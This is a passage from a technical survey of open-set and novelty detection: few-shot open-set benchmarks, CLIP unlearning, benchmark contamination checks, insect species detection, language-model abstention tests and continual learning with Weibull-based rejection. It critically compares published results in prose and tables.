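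Dong and colleagues compared four ways of adapting a pretrained network, each with six detection scores. On ImageNet with two images per class, the energy score had an average AUROC of 69.1% when they retrained the whole network and 87.6% when they trained only the final layer. The gap narrowed with more data, to 86.8% and 91.2% with 16 images per class and 91.1% and 91.7% with all the training data. Retraining the whole network on a few images seems to destroy general features that help with detection.

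The unknowns in this benchmark are often easy. AUROC was 99.6% with two images of each food and only the final layer trained, but the unknowns were scenes, textures and plants. The unknowns for ImageNet include selections from Places and Textures, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from the known classes. The benchmark measures how detection worsens when training data is scarce, but its AUROCs aren't comparable with those from episodes.

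### Distances, thresholds and negative prototypes

In *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021) objected to PEELER's use of simulated unknowns. They found that detection depended heavily on how close the simulated unknown classes were to the known ones. Liu and colleagues had reported that their results hardly changed with the number of simulated unknown classes, but that experiment didn't vary how close those classes were to the known ones.

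Jeong and colleagues' own method, SnaTCHer, trains without unknowns. It uses a function that adjusts the five prototypes in relation to one another, and it makes its decision as follows:

1. Find the prototype closest to the query.
2. Put the query's features in that prototype's place.
3. Adjust both the original set of prototypes and the altered set.
4. Add up the distances between corresponding members of the two adjusted sets, and reject the query if the total is large.

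The idea is that a query from the predicted class should be able to stand in for its prototype without disturbing the others.

A simpler change, scoring queries by their distance to the nearest prototype, accounts for much of SnaTCHer's advantage. On tieredImageNet, a larger few-shot dataset with 608 classes, a plain prototypical network scored by its highest class probability had AUROCs of 60.7% at one shot and 65.0% at five. Scoring the same network by distance raised them to 72.4% and 79.2%. PEELER reached 65.2% and 73.3% despite training on unknowns, and the best SnaTCHer variants reached about 75% and 82%.

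The reason is the same as for the maximum logit. A query at distances of 1 and 5 from two prototypes gets the same probabilities as one at distances of 11 and 15, although the second query is far from both prototypes.

Nag and colleagues criticise PEELER for a different reason. They consider equal probabilities an inaccurate target for unknown inputs because, if the known classes are dogs, birds and trucks, an unknown cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Equal probabilities are still the output PEELER's designers want, and training the network to produce them could teach it how cats differ from dogs. But what it learns may not carry over to a pair of similar classes that it never saw in training.

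In *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2020) found the best threshold for each of 45,000 simulated episodes, using a version of PEELER with improved prototypes. These thresholds covered most of the range from 0 to 1, so a single threshold suits some episodes and fails in others. The average of 600 separate AUROCs doesn't show this, because each AUROC is calculated from known and unknown queries in the same episode.

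Suppose the known queries score 0.9 and 0.8 in one episode and the unknown ones 0.7 and 0.6. In a second episode, the known queries score 0.5 and 0.4 and the unknown ones 0.3 and 0.2. AUROC is 1 in each episode, but pooling the scores lowers it to 0.75, and no single threshold classifies all eight queries correctly.

Huang and colleagues' solution is a negative prototype, an extra point that a small network generates from the five class prototypes. The system rejects a query that is more similar to the negative prototype than to any class, so each episode gets its own threshold. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the known classes and the unknown one. Ordinary PEELER scored between 34.0% and 41.4%, depending on the threshold, and the version with improved prototypes reached 45.3% at the best of four thresholds. Using the average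 of the five class prototypes as the negative prototype gave 45.6%. Generating five negative prototypes raised the score to 48.2%, or 50.1% if the generator also had information about the class names.

They also trained on pairs of episodes in which the known classes of one were the unknown classes of the other. This trains the model on the reversal that makes the problem unusual, but it raised one-shot AUROC on miniImageNet by only 0.6 points.

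*Learning Unknowns from Unknowns* (2024) generates negative prototypes from what the network learned about simulated unknowns in training, so that the prototypes contain less information about the known classes and cover more of the space around them. In *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) create artificial features for known and unknown classes, using a curved space suited to hierarchies. Their method, HDFA, has the highest AUROCs in their comparison on miniImageNet, part of which is shown here.

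| Method | Accuracy, 1 shot | AUROC, 1 shot | Accuracy, 5 shots | AUROC, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 64.0% | 51.8% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| PEELER | 65.9% | 60.6% | 80.6% | 67.4% |
| SnaTCHer-L | 67.6% | 69.4% | 82.4% | 76.2% |
| Negative prototypes, without class names | 68.1% | 72.4% | 83.1% | 79.9% |
| HDFA | 70.5% | 76.5% | 82.9% | 84.6% |

From the first row to the last, AUROC rose by more than 24 points at both one and five shots, while accuracy rose by 6.5 points at one shot and 2.8 at five. Few-shot detection can evidently improve a lot without much improvement in classification. But the first row uses class probability as its score, and some of the AUROC gain probably comes from dropping it.

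### Few-shot action recognition

Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, extended these episodes to video. They adapted five datasets, keeping the training and test classes separate:

- HMDB51, with 31 training and 10 test classes of human actions;
- UCF101, also human actions, with 70 and 21;
- SSv2, which shows people handling objects, with 64 and 24;
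- NTURGBD, human actions again, with 57 and 25;
- Diving48, different types of dive, with 32 and 15.

Each episode has five known classes with one or five videos each, and the unknown queries come from the remaining test classes. The benchmark uses two existing few-shot models, STRM and SAFSAR. STRM compares features of individual frames and their order. SAFSAR uses a video network pretrained on a large collection of human actions, along with text information about the classes.

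Berti and colleagues combined each model with four approaches. The baseline is not trained on unknowns and uses the maximum logit for SAFSAR and the softmax probability for STRM. The entropic loss trains the model to assign equal probability to each class when a video is unknown, and the garbage class adds one learned prototype for everything unknown. FR-Disc, their own method, subtracts the features of the closest support class from those of the query and passes the difference to a small network trained to tell known queries from unknown ones.

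| Model and shots | Dataset | Baseline | Entropic loss | Garbage class | FR-Disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFSAR, 1 | Diving48 | 63.5 / 68.5 | 64.4 / 68.6 | 65.0 / 70.2 | 68.8 / 71.3 |
| SAFSAR, 1 | SSv2 | 62.1 / 70.4 | 63.0 / 71.6 | 62.5 / 69.2 | 63.4 / 72.2 |
| SAFSAR, 1 | NTURGBD | 88.3 / 87.8 | 87.6 / 88.2 | 89.1 / 89.3 | 90.0 / 89.8 |
| SAFSAR, 1 | HMDB51 | 65.3 / 70.8 | 69.2 / 74.6 | 62.9 / 69.0 | 72.4 / 77.5 |
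| SAFSAR, 1 | UCF101 | 95.0 / 94.6 | 94.8 / 95.2 | 80.0 / 75.2 | 95.7 / 95.2 |
| SAFSAR, 5 | Diving48 | 74.1 / 71.5 | 72.8 / 74.6 | 76.3 / 75.8 | 78.6 / 76.6 |
| SAFSAR, 5 | SSv2 | 74.1 / 77.1 | 73.8 / 79.6 | 76.2 / 77.6 | 77.9 / 81.6 |
| SAFSAR, 5 | NTURGBD | 91.6 / 91.4 | 91.9 / 91.9 | 92.4 / 89.4 | 95.5 / 94.3 |
| SAFSAR, 5 | HMDB51 | 79.7 / 81.8 | 80.2 / 81.5 | 76.7 / 76.5 | 85.2 / 87.9 |
| SAFSAR, 5 | UCF101 | 98.3 / 98.0 | 98.8 / 98.3 | 86.3 / 81.9 | 99.3 / 98.9 |
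| STRM, 5 | Diving48 | 74.7 / 58.9 | 73.6 / 67.0 | 73.2 / 71.7 | 77.7 / 75.7 |
| STRM, 5 | SSv2 | 65.3 / 61.9 | 63.6 / 64.3 | 43.1 / 58.2 | 65.5 / 70.8 |
| STRM, 5 | NTURGBD | 95.1 / 74.7 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 85.7 / 80.3 | 93.3 / 92.3 |
| STRM, 5 | HMDB51 | 75.9 / 70.5 | 75.2 / 75.2 | 71.1 / 78.9 | 75.5 / 77.6 |
| STRM, 5 | UCF101 | 95.5 / 86.8 | 95.1 / 90.4 | 95.6 / 93.4 | 95.8 / 93.6 |

*Accuracy on known queries / AUROC, in percent.*

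FR-Disc has the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 rows. It leads the baseline by about 1 to 7 points with SAFSAR and by 7 to 18 points with STRM. The comparison doesn't include SnaTCHer or generated negative prototypes, so it doesn't show whether FR-Disc would beat the stronger methods developed for images.

The garbage class is unreliable. It cut SAFSAR's accuracy and AUROC sharply on UCF101, where Berti and colleagues suspect that it memorised the backgrounds of the training videos. They also describe a general decline in STRM's detection with a garbage class, but their own AUROCs rose on four of the five datasets. (The paper gives OSCR as well, but for STRM's baseline it exceeds AUROC on three datasets. That is impossible if both measures use the same scores, so AUROC is the safer guide here.)

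Across the five datasets, the baseline's accuracy and detection correlated at 0.84 for STRM, and at 0.99 and 0.97 for SAFSAR with one and five shots. Some of this correlation must reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, as with the similar figure from Vaze and colleagues. On NTURGBD at five shots, STRM was more accurate than SAFSAR (95.1% against 91.6%), but its AUROC was almost 17 points lower. The two baselines use different scores, which may explain part of the gap.

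The benchmark also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still make many wrong decisions at a fixed threshold. Berti and colleagues measured how often each system correctly accepted or rejected a query at a threshold of 0.5. On UCF101, STRM's baseline had an AUROC of 86.8%, but only 51.2% of its decisions were correct, which is close to chance. With FR-Disc, AUROC was 93.6% and 63.5% of decisions were correct.

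### Equal numbers, shared sources and simulated unknowns

Nearly all these tests use equal numbers of known and unknown queries, typically 75 of each. This balance doesn't affect AUROC, but a much smaller share of alarms would be correct if unknowns were rare.

A method can also rely on the equal split. Yu and colleagues label the 75 queries with the highest novelty scores as unknown when they calculate their detection results. A user wouldn't know that exactly half of the queries were unknown. AUROC doesn't require such a cut-off.

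In most episodes, the known and unknown classes also come from the same dataset. Jeong and colleagues tested other combinations with networks trained on tieredImageNet:

| Known classes | Unknown classes | PEELER, 1 / 5 shots | SnaTCHer-L, 1 / 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet | tieredImageNet | 65.2% / 73.3% | 75.0% / 80.8% |
| tieredImageNet | Birds | 67.6% / 76.1% | 83.7% / 90.2% |
| Birds | tieredImageNet | 57.6% / 64.4% | 63.6% / 69.4% |
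| Birds | Birds | 58.6% / 66.0% | 64.8% / 70.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that unknowns from another dataset are easier to detect. That is true in the second row but not in the third, where general objects were slightly harder to tell from known birds than other birds were. Detection seems to depend as much on the classes the network has to accept as on those it has to reject. They also acknowledge that their unknowns are always ordinary images of other classes and never, for example, images altered to deceive the network.

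Training on simulated unknowns gives a method a subtler advantage. PEELER, the negative prototypes and FR-Disc all train on unknown queries from the same dataset as the test. The test classes are new, but the methods have already trained on the same kind of photograph or video, and on classes that typically differ by about as much. GROOS also trained this way, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 90.2% to 74.3% when the training episodes came from ImageNet instead. The nearest-prototype score fell less, from 88.6% to 80.1%.

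The small number of test classes limits how far the averages generalize. Five known and five unknown classes can be drawn from miniImageNet's 20 test classes in about 47 million ways, but every episode uses half of the same 20. The published margins of error, usually under one point, measure variation between episodes, not how a method's results would change with 20 different classes. An episode also ends when the learner rejects a query, so it doesn't test whether the learner could then learn the new class from a few labels.

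## Few-shot tests on models that saw the classes in pretraining

The 20 test classes of miniImageNet count as new because researchers keep their images out of the training data. This precaution fails when a few-shot method starts from a network that another group pretrained on web images. If an episode's support set contains no school bus, a picture of one is an unknown query, even if the network saw many school buses in pretraining. "Unseen" can therefore mean that a class is not in the current list of labels, or that the network has never trained on it. Experimenters usually can't check the network's training data, although they can choose the labels.

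The problem is clearest with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. It turns images and texts into vectors of the same length and places matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a lion" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose phrase vector is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images.

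Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, study classes that are missing only from the list of names given to the model. They adapted a CLIP-style model to unlabelled photographs but gave it only some of the class names. Models adapted this way tend to assign photographs of the omitted classes to the listed ones. *OODBench* (2026) uses the stricter sense of "unseen". For models that handle images and text, it defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes with zero probability in the training data. Outsiders can't verify that a class meets this definition for CLIP, because CLIP's training data isn't public.

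### Removing classes from CLIP

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, argue that the usual tests of few-shot methods for CLIP mostly measure what CLIP already knew. They wanted a test in which everything the model knows about a class comes from the few labelled examples. Retraining CLIP without the test classes was out of the question, so they used unlearning, which alters a trained network to remove selected knowledge:

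1. Collect images of the classes to remove (the forget set) and images of other things (the retain set).
2. For each parameter of the network, calculate its Fisher information on each set, F(forget) and F(retain). This measures how strongly the classification loss depends on the parameter.
3. If F(forget) is more than α times F(retain), multiply the parameter by λ × F(retain) / F(forget), or by 1 if that is smaller. Otherwise, leave it alone.

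For example, with α = 5 and λ = 1, a parameter that matters ten times as much for dogs as for the retained images shrinks to a tenth of its value, while one that matters only twice as much is unchanged.

Kravets and colleagues removed seven datasets from CLIP, one at a time: dogs, cars, flowers, birds, aircraft, human actions and a mixed set of objects. Zero-shot accuracy on the removed classes fell to about 3.5% on average (the paper prints 0.035, evidently as a fraction). On five other datasets, including foods, scenes and satellite images, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on average.

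They then adapted the altered CLIP with 13 existing few-shot methods and their own, SEPRES, using between 1 and 16 labelled images per class. Most of these methods leave CLIP's weights fixed and train small additions. CoOp, for instance, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from the examples.

| Method | Original CLIP, all shots | After unlearning, all shots | After unlearning, 1 shot | After unlearning, 16 shots |
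|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.4% | 15.4% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| CLIP-LoRA | 74.9% | 19.2% | 7.9% | 30.4% |
| PromptSRC | 74.7% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| SEPRES | 75.4% | 56.4% | 32.7% | 76.9% |

*Average accuracy over the seven datasets.*

The 13 existing methods lost 55 points on average after unlearning, and some changed rank. PromptSRC, for example, went from slightly behind CLIP-LoRA to slightly ahead of it.

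All the queries in this experiment belong to the support classes, so it tests how well a method learns new classes, not whether it rejects unknown ones. Open-set episodes, which do test rejection, have the same weakness when they use a pretrained network. A method may reject a query because the network learned to recognize its class in pretraining, and this is little evidence of how the method would handle a class the network has never seen.

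### What unlearning can leave behind

A network can fail to name a class and still retain much of what it learned about that class. To check for this, Kravets and colleagues trained smaller versions of CLIP from scratch on ImageNet. They trained one version on all the classes and then made it unlearn the dogs, birds or vehicles, and they trained the others without those classes.

| Method | Never trained, all shots | Unlearned, all shots | Never trained, 16 shots | Unlearned, 16 shots |
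|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 existing methods | 6.7% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| TaskRes (one of the 13) | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 16.4% |
| SEPRES | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 41.8% |

*Accuracy on the removed classes, averaged over dogs, birds and vehicles.*

Kravets and colleagues conclude that unlearning and exclusion have similar effects. That is fair for most of the existing methods, although their accuracies are so low that there is little room for a difference to show. But it isn't true of SEPRES, which, with 16 images per class, reached 56.4% on birds that the network had unlearned and only 28.6% on birds it had never seen. If unlearning had removed everything, the two figures should be close. The networks that never saw the classes were also somewhat less accurate on the remaining classes, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

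TaskRes shows a similar gap at 16 shots, and both methods learn a correction that they add to the text vector of each class. The gap may arise because unlearning mainly broke the link between the images and the class names, but left image features that could still be used to distinguish the classes. A method that adjusts the text vectors could then restore the link from a few examples. Two-dimensional plots of the features count against this explanation, since they show the unlearned classes overlapping about as much as classes the network never saw, but such plots discard most of the detail.

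SEPRES's average of 56.4% over the seven datasets after unlearning therefore likely overstates how well it learns truly new classes. The collapse of the other methods is better supported, though the check used much weaker models than the original CLIP. According to the paper's supplement, unlearning "cannot be easily guaranteed", and thorough removal can also reduce accuracy on unrelated data. Another unlearning method, SalUn, brought accuracy on three of the datasets down to zero, but accuracy on the five unrelated datasets fell by 36 points.

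### Contamination in medical benchmarks

Researchers can look for signs that a model trained on the test data, rather than altering the model. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) applied four contamination detectors to four open models, using three sets of medical images with questions and answers (SLAKE-En, PathVQA and VQA-RAD). They also tested the detectors themselves.

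One detector looks for near-copies of the test images among 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a collection that often goes into pretraining data. It flagged 19.8% of SLAKE-En's images with one image encoder and 4.2% with a stricter one, compared with 4.9% and 0.9% for VQA-RAD. Xu and colleagues inspected all 20 distinct SLAKE-En images that either encoder had flagged. At most one was a true duplicate, and the rest showed the same view, such as a frontal chest X-ray, of a different patient. On the whole, the models also assigned the correct answers no higher probability for flagged images than for the others.

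Another detector uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark should assign the whole set about the same likelihood in any order. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the published order was unusually likely for all four models and for a fifth, MedGemma, but not for BLIP-2, an older model with no known medical training. This is good evidence of contamination, though the public copy contains only a training split, which developers may have used legitimately.

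On the three held-out benchmarks, the order test gave two alarms in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The alarm for LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA was probably false, because BLIP-2 triggered it too. PathVQA lists questions from the same source slide together, which can make the published order more likely even without a leak. The alarm for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En remained after comparison with BLIP-2 and a second non-medical model, but a stronger model might detect patterns in the published order that those two miss.

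The last two detectors look for questions that are suspiciously easy for a model, and for overlap in these questions between models. On SLAKE-En, CheXagent, LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 all had the same 25 easiest questions, and most of these had very short answers, such as yes or no, so Xu and colleagues withdrew their original interpretation that the match between CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision was a sign of shared training data.

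VQA-RAD passed the order test for every model, and the paper recommends it as the safer benchmark. Its classes are still not new to the models, which were almost certainly trained on many other chest X-rays. All four detectors look for leaked test items, so they can miss cases where a model learned a class well from other images.

### ImageNet-X and harder label splits

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) accept that CLIP may have seen all the classes and make the known and unknown labels harder to tell apart. Their ImageNet-X benchmark divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 unknown, splitting classes that share an immediate parent in ImageNet's tree. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is unknown. Both halves come from the same dataset, so a detector cannot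 succeed by relying on differences in photographic style.

The table shows five of the nine CLIP-based detectors tested. MCM uses only the known class names. NegLabel, CLIPN-A, NegPrompt and IDPrompt also use extra labels or prompts that represent unknown classes.

| Method | Usual easy unknowns | Usual hard unknowns | ImageNet-X | Camera-trap animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
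| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 61.6% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| IDPrompt | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 60.2% |

*AUROC. The camera-trap test also includes photographs from new locations.*

NegLabel ranked first on the easy unknowns but eighth of the nine methods on ImageNet-X. Still, eight of the nine did better on ImageNet-X than on the usual hard sets, perhaps because it has half as many known classes, or because one of the hard sets contains many known objects.

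On the camera-trap photographs, few-shot training improved classification but not detection. CLIP without few-shot training classified only 7.6% of the known animals correctly at familiar locations, and CoOp raised this to 40.8%. But CoOp's AUROC was 71.4%, lower than the 76.4% for MCM, which had no few-shot training. On satellite images of buildings and land use, all nine methods had an AUROC between 51% and 57%, close to chance.

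### Species that few people have seen

Researchers can also collect novel inputs from the world. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from photographs of moths in northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America. Scientists have not yet described most insect species, so a monitoring camera will regularly photograph species that no training set contains.

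Each region has three kinds of unknown: moths from in and around the region, moths from Australia, and other animals such as beetles or spiders. Most of the networks in the benchmark started from random weights, so the experimenters knew exactly which species those networks had seen.

| Region | Known species | Local unknown species | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, Australian moths | AUROC, non-moths |
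|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 617 | 86.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 458 | 86.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Central America | 636 | 1,724 | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

*Results with the maximum softmax probability.*

Few of the 38 methods improved on these figures for local moths. The maximum logit, which had done well on other fine-grained tests, reached only 73.8% in North America and 70.7% in Europe. Training on other moth species as examples of unknowns helped most in Central America, where it raised AUROC on local moths to 90.0%. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported an average AUROC of 98.4% for that region, also using extra species. Its accuracy on known species was 95.2%, compared with about 86% for the best networks in the original benchmark, so a stronger classifier may account for part of the gain.

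The local unknowns are described species with public photographs, which could be in a web-trained model's pretraining data. For a stricter test, Chen, Lang and colleagues collected 197 images on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species absent from the training data. DNA evidence suggests that 59 of these are probably new to science. A new species has no name yet, so no caption in the pretraining data could have named it. The post-hoc detectors that did well on the benchmark's local moths also tended to flag more of the island's species when false alarms were limited to 5%.

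They also tested BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on many species, after removing any unknown moths from the test that were in its pretraining data. With the softmax score, BioCLIP had an AUROC of 90.2% on local moths, compared with 85.0% for a similar network pretrained on ImageNet. This may overstate BioCLIP's advantage, because if its pretraining included many of the known moths but none of the unknown ones, familiarity alone could help it separate the two groups.

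### Questions with no answer

Language models train on so much text that it is hard to find a subject they have never encountered. One alternative is to ask questions that no amount of training would let them answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or recent events, or lack necessary information. Some of those that lack information are mathematics and science problems with the background deleted and only the final question kept.

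A second language model classified each response by whether it abstained, for example by saying the answer is unknown or asking for the missing details. Its labels matched those of human judges 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics, and models often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Instructions that described when to abstain helped. The only questions that most models handled well were those with no known answer.

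Newer models show the same pattern. Wizwand lists results from May 2026 on its page *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* and on its pages about mathematics problems, recent events and false premises. These include results for *TIAR* (2026), a method that trains a small model to abstain.

| Unanswerable questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | TIAR (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
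| No known answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Mathematics with missing information | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 56.6% |
| Recent events | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| False premises | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 51.9% |

*Recall. The percentages fit samples of only 23 to 56 unanswerable questions, so small differences mean little.*

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests abstention on instructions for robots, also found that more reasoning reduced abstention in the GPT 5.4 family and that model size had little effect.

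*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) comes closer to an open-set test. It gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had one of the largest increases, 11.1 points, but it had already abstained on 63% of the questions when the correct answer was present, compared with 0.2% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Some of the failures to abstain may reflect gaps in Arctic knowledge rather than a bias against abstaining, because a model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect that it is missing.

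## Continual learners tested on data from outside their benchmark

Pretraining is less of a problem in many continual learning experiments because the networks start from random weights and train only on small public datasets. Any class outside those datasets is new to them. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the standard tests for including no such classes.

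### The case against the usual benchmarks

Mundt and colleagues describe the typical continual learning benchmark, such as Split CIFAR-100, as an old dataset cut into a sequence and used mostly to measure forgetting. These benchmarks contain no unknown or damaged test images, although researchers had documented by 1990 that neural networks give confident answers to meaningless inputs.

*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) had already objected to an "almost exclusive focus on forgetting". But the alternatives it proposed, such as accuracy over time, transfer between tasks, memory use and compute use, can all be measured without unknown inputs.

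Mundt and colleagues also criticise researchers for paying little attention to the order of tasks and the overlap between them. Only four of the many papers they review examine task order, and two of these conclude from five random orders that it hardly matters. Other papers use 50 or 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the choice of classes can strongly affect the results.

Even small details of training can make comparisons unfair. In one experiment, Mundt and colleagues kept the same stored images of old classes but changed how often those images appeared in each training batch. Accuracy changed by more than five points, which is larger than many published differences between methods.

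### Rejection by distance in latent space

Their proposed remedy is a single estimate of where the known data ends. A learner can use it to reject unknown inputs, choose images to label, and decide which old images to keep. The estimate comes from a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached:

1. An encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over latent vectors, which are lists of 60 numbers.
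2. A decoder reconstructs the image from a latent vector drawn from this distribution, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the same vector.
3. After training, the system averages the latent vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. This average is the class centre.
4. It measures how far each of these images lies from its class centre, and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
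5. For a new image, it calculates an outlier probability for each class and keeps the lowest. It rejects the image if this value exceeds a threshold.

Training maximises

log p(x | z) + log p(y | z) − β × KL

averaged over latent vectors z drawn for each image x with label y. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards correct classification. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a standard bell curve, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

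The reconstruction term is meant to address the failure in which a network that had learned cats couldn't recognise dogs as new. A network that has to reconstruct the image as well as classify it must keep more detail, some of which may distinguish a new class.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, which OpenMax also uses. For an image at distance d from a class centre, the outlier probability is

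1 − exp(−[(d − τ) / λ]^κ)

where τ, λ and κ are fitted separately for each class. If τ = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and κ = 2, an image at distance 0.15 has an outlier probability of 22%, and one at distance 0.3 has 98%. Unlike a detection score, a high value means that the image is probably unknown.

If every class had the same τ, λ and κ, this formula would rank images in the same order as plain distance to the nearest centre. The Weibull fit can therefore improve the ranking only by accounting for differences in how spread out the classes are. The main published comparisons test the method against confidence and reconstruction error but not plain distance, so they don't show how much extreme value theory itself contributes.

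### What the networks rejected

The 2020 paper relies on two earlier papers for evidence that the method rejects unknown inputs. In *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019) trained the model on one dataset and tested it on others. They set each threshold to accept 95% of held-out known images, so the share of unknown images rejected is 100% minus FPR95.

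The table shows the results after training on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Rejecting images with high entropy (evenly spread class probabilities) is a form of confidence-based rejection.

| Test images | Entropy | Reconstruction error | Weibull method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 66.9% | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 56.1% | 28.7% | 96.1% |
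| Spoken digits, as spectrograms (AudioMNIST) | 61.9% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 37.9% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| Clothing (known classes) | 5.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

*Share of images rejected.*

The Weibull method did well on every dataset, while entropy and reconstruction error were unreliable. Reconstruction error rejected fewer handwritten digits than pictures of clothing, perhaps because digits on a blank background are easy to reconstruct. When the model was trained on MNIST instead, entropy rejected at least 95% of the inputs from every other dataset, so the other methods could do little better.

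Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, tested whether the decoder was necessary. They compared an ordinary classifier to variational classifiers that had an encoder like the one above, both with and without a decoder. They also tried dropout sampling, which averages 50 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off.

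| Network | Trained on clothing, tested on house numbers | Trained on house numbers, tested on MNIST | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 18.2% / 30.7% | 18.6% / 23.5% | 74.0% / 83.0% |
| Variational, no decoder | 28.8% / 32.1% | 21.2% / 24.9% | 82.3% / 88.7% |
| Variational, with decoder | 38.9% / 88.8% | 30.1% / 70.7% | 81.6% / 95.1% |
| No decoder, dropout sampling | 48.2% / 58.7% | 95.3% / 95.0% | 85.9% / 94.9% |
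| With decoder, dropout sampling | 50.0% / 94.5% | 100% / 100% | 82.2% / 93.0% |

*Share of images rejected by entropy / by the Weibull method.*

In the first column, adding a decoder raised the Weibull method's rejection rate from 32.1% to 88.8%, which is good evidence that modeling the images themselves can help. It doesn't always help, however, since with dropout sampling, the network trained on house numbers rejected slightly more of CIFAR-10 without a decoder than with one.

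The paper also states that the Weibull method outperformed prediction uncertainty in all cases, but its results include exceptions. For an ordinary classifier trained on MNIST, entropy rejected 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images and the Weibull method rejected 87.6%.

None of these rejection rates was measured on a network that had learned a sequence of tasks, so they don't reflect a difficulty specific to continual learning. The model doesn't store old images, so it generates substitutes and trains on them along with the new data. After several tasks, the centres and Weibull fits for old classes depend on generated images, and errors in those images could move the boundary between known and unknown inputs.

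The sequence experiments show that the boundary helps prevent forgetting. Before generating an old image, the system can discard any latent vector with an outlier probability above 1%. After five tasks of two classes each, this filter raised accuracy from 64.3% to 93.2% on MNIST, from 58.8% to 69.9% on FashionMNIST, and from 81.5% to 87.7% on spoken digits. All the test inputs in that experiment belonged to classes the network had learned.

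### Choosing data to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. A common strategy is to pick the examples for which the network's predictions are most uncertain, but these may be blurred or noisy images that add little to its training. Mundt and colleagues instead choose images with outlier probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95, which should be unfamiliar enough to be useful but not so unfamiliar that they are probably noise.

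They started with 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 100 at a time. They then repeated the experiment after corrupting 7.5% of the pool with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy with 2,900 labelled images, averaged over five runs.

| How the images were chosen | Clean pool | Partly corrupted pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 53.5% |
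| Lowest confidence | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Highest entropy | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Largest reconstruction error | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| Clustering (k-means) | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| Weibull method | 57.4% | 56.8% |

With corrupted images in the pool, every method except the Weibull one did worse than random choice. The others probably picked too many corrupted images, but the paper reports only accuracy, not how many corrupted images each method chose or what share it rejected.

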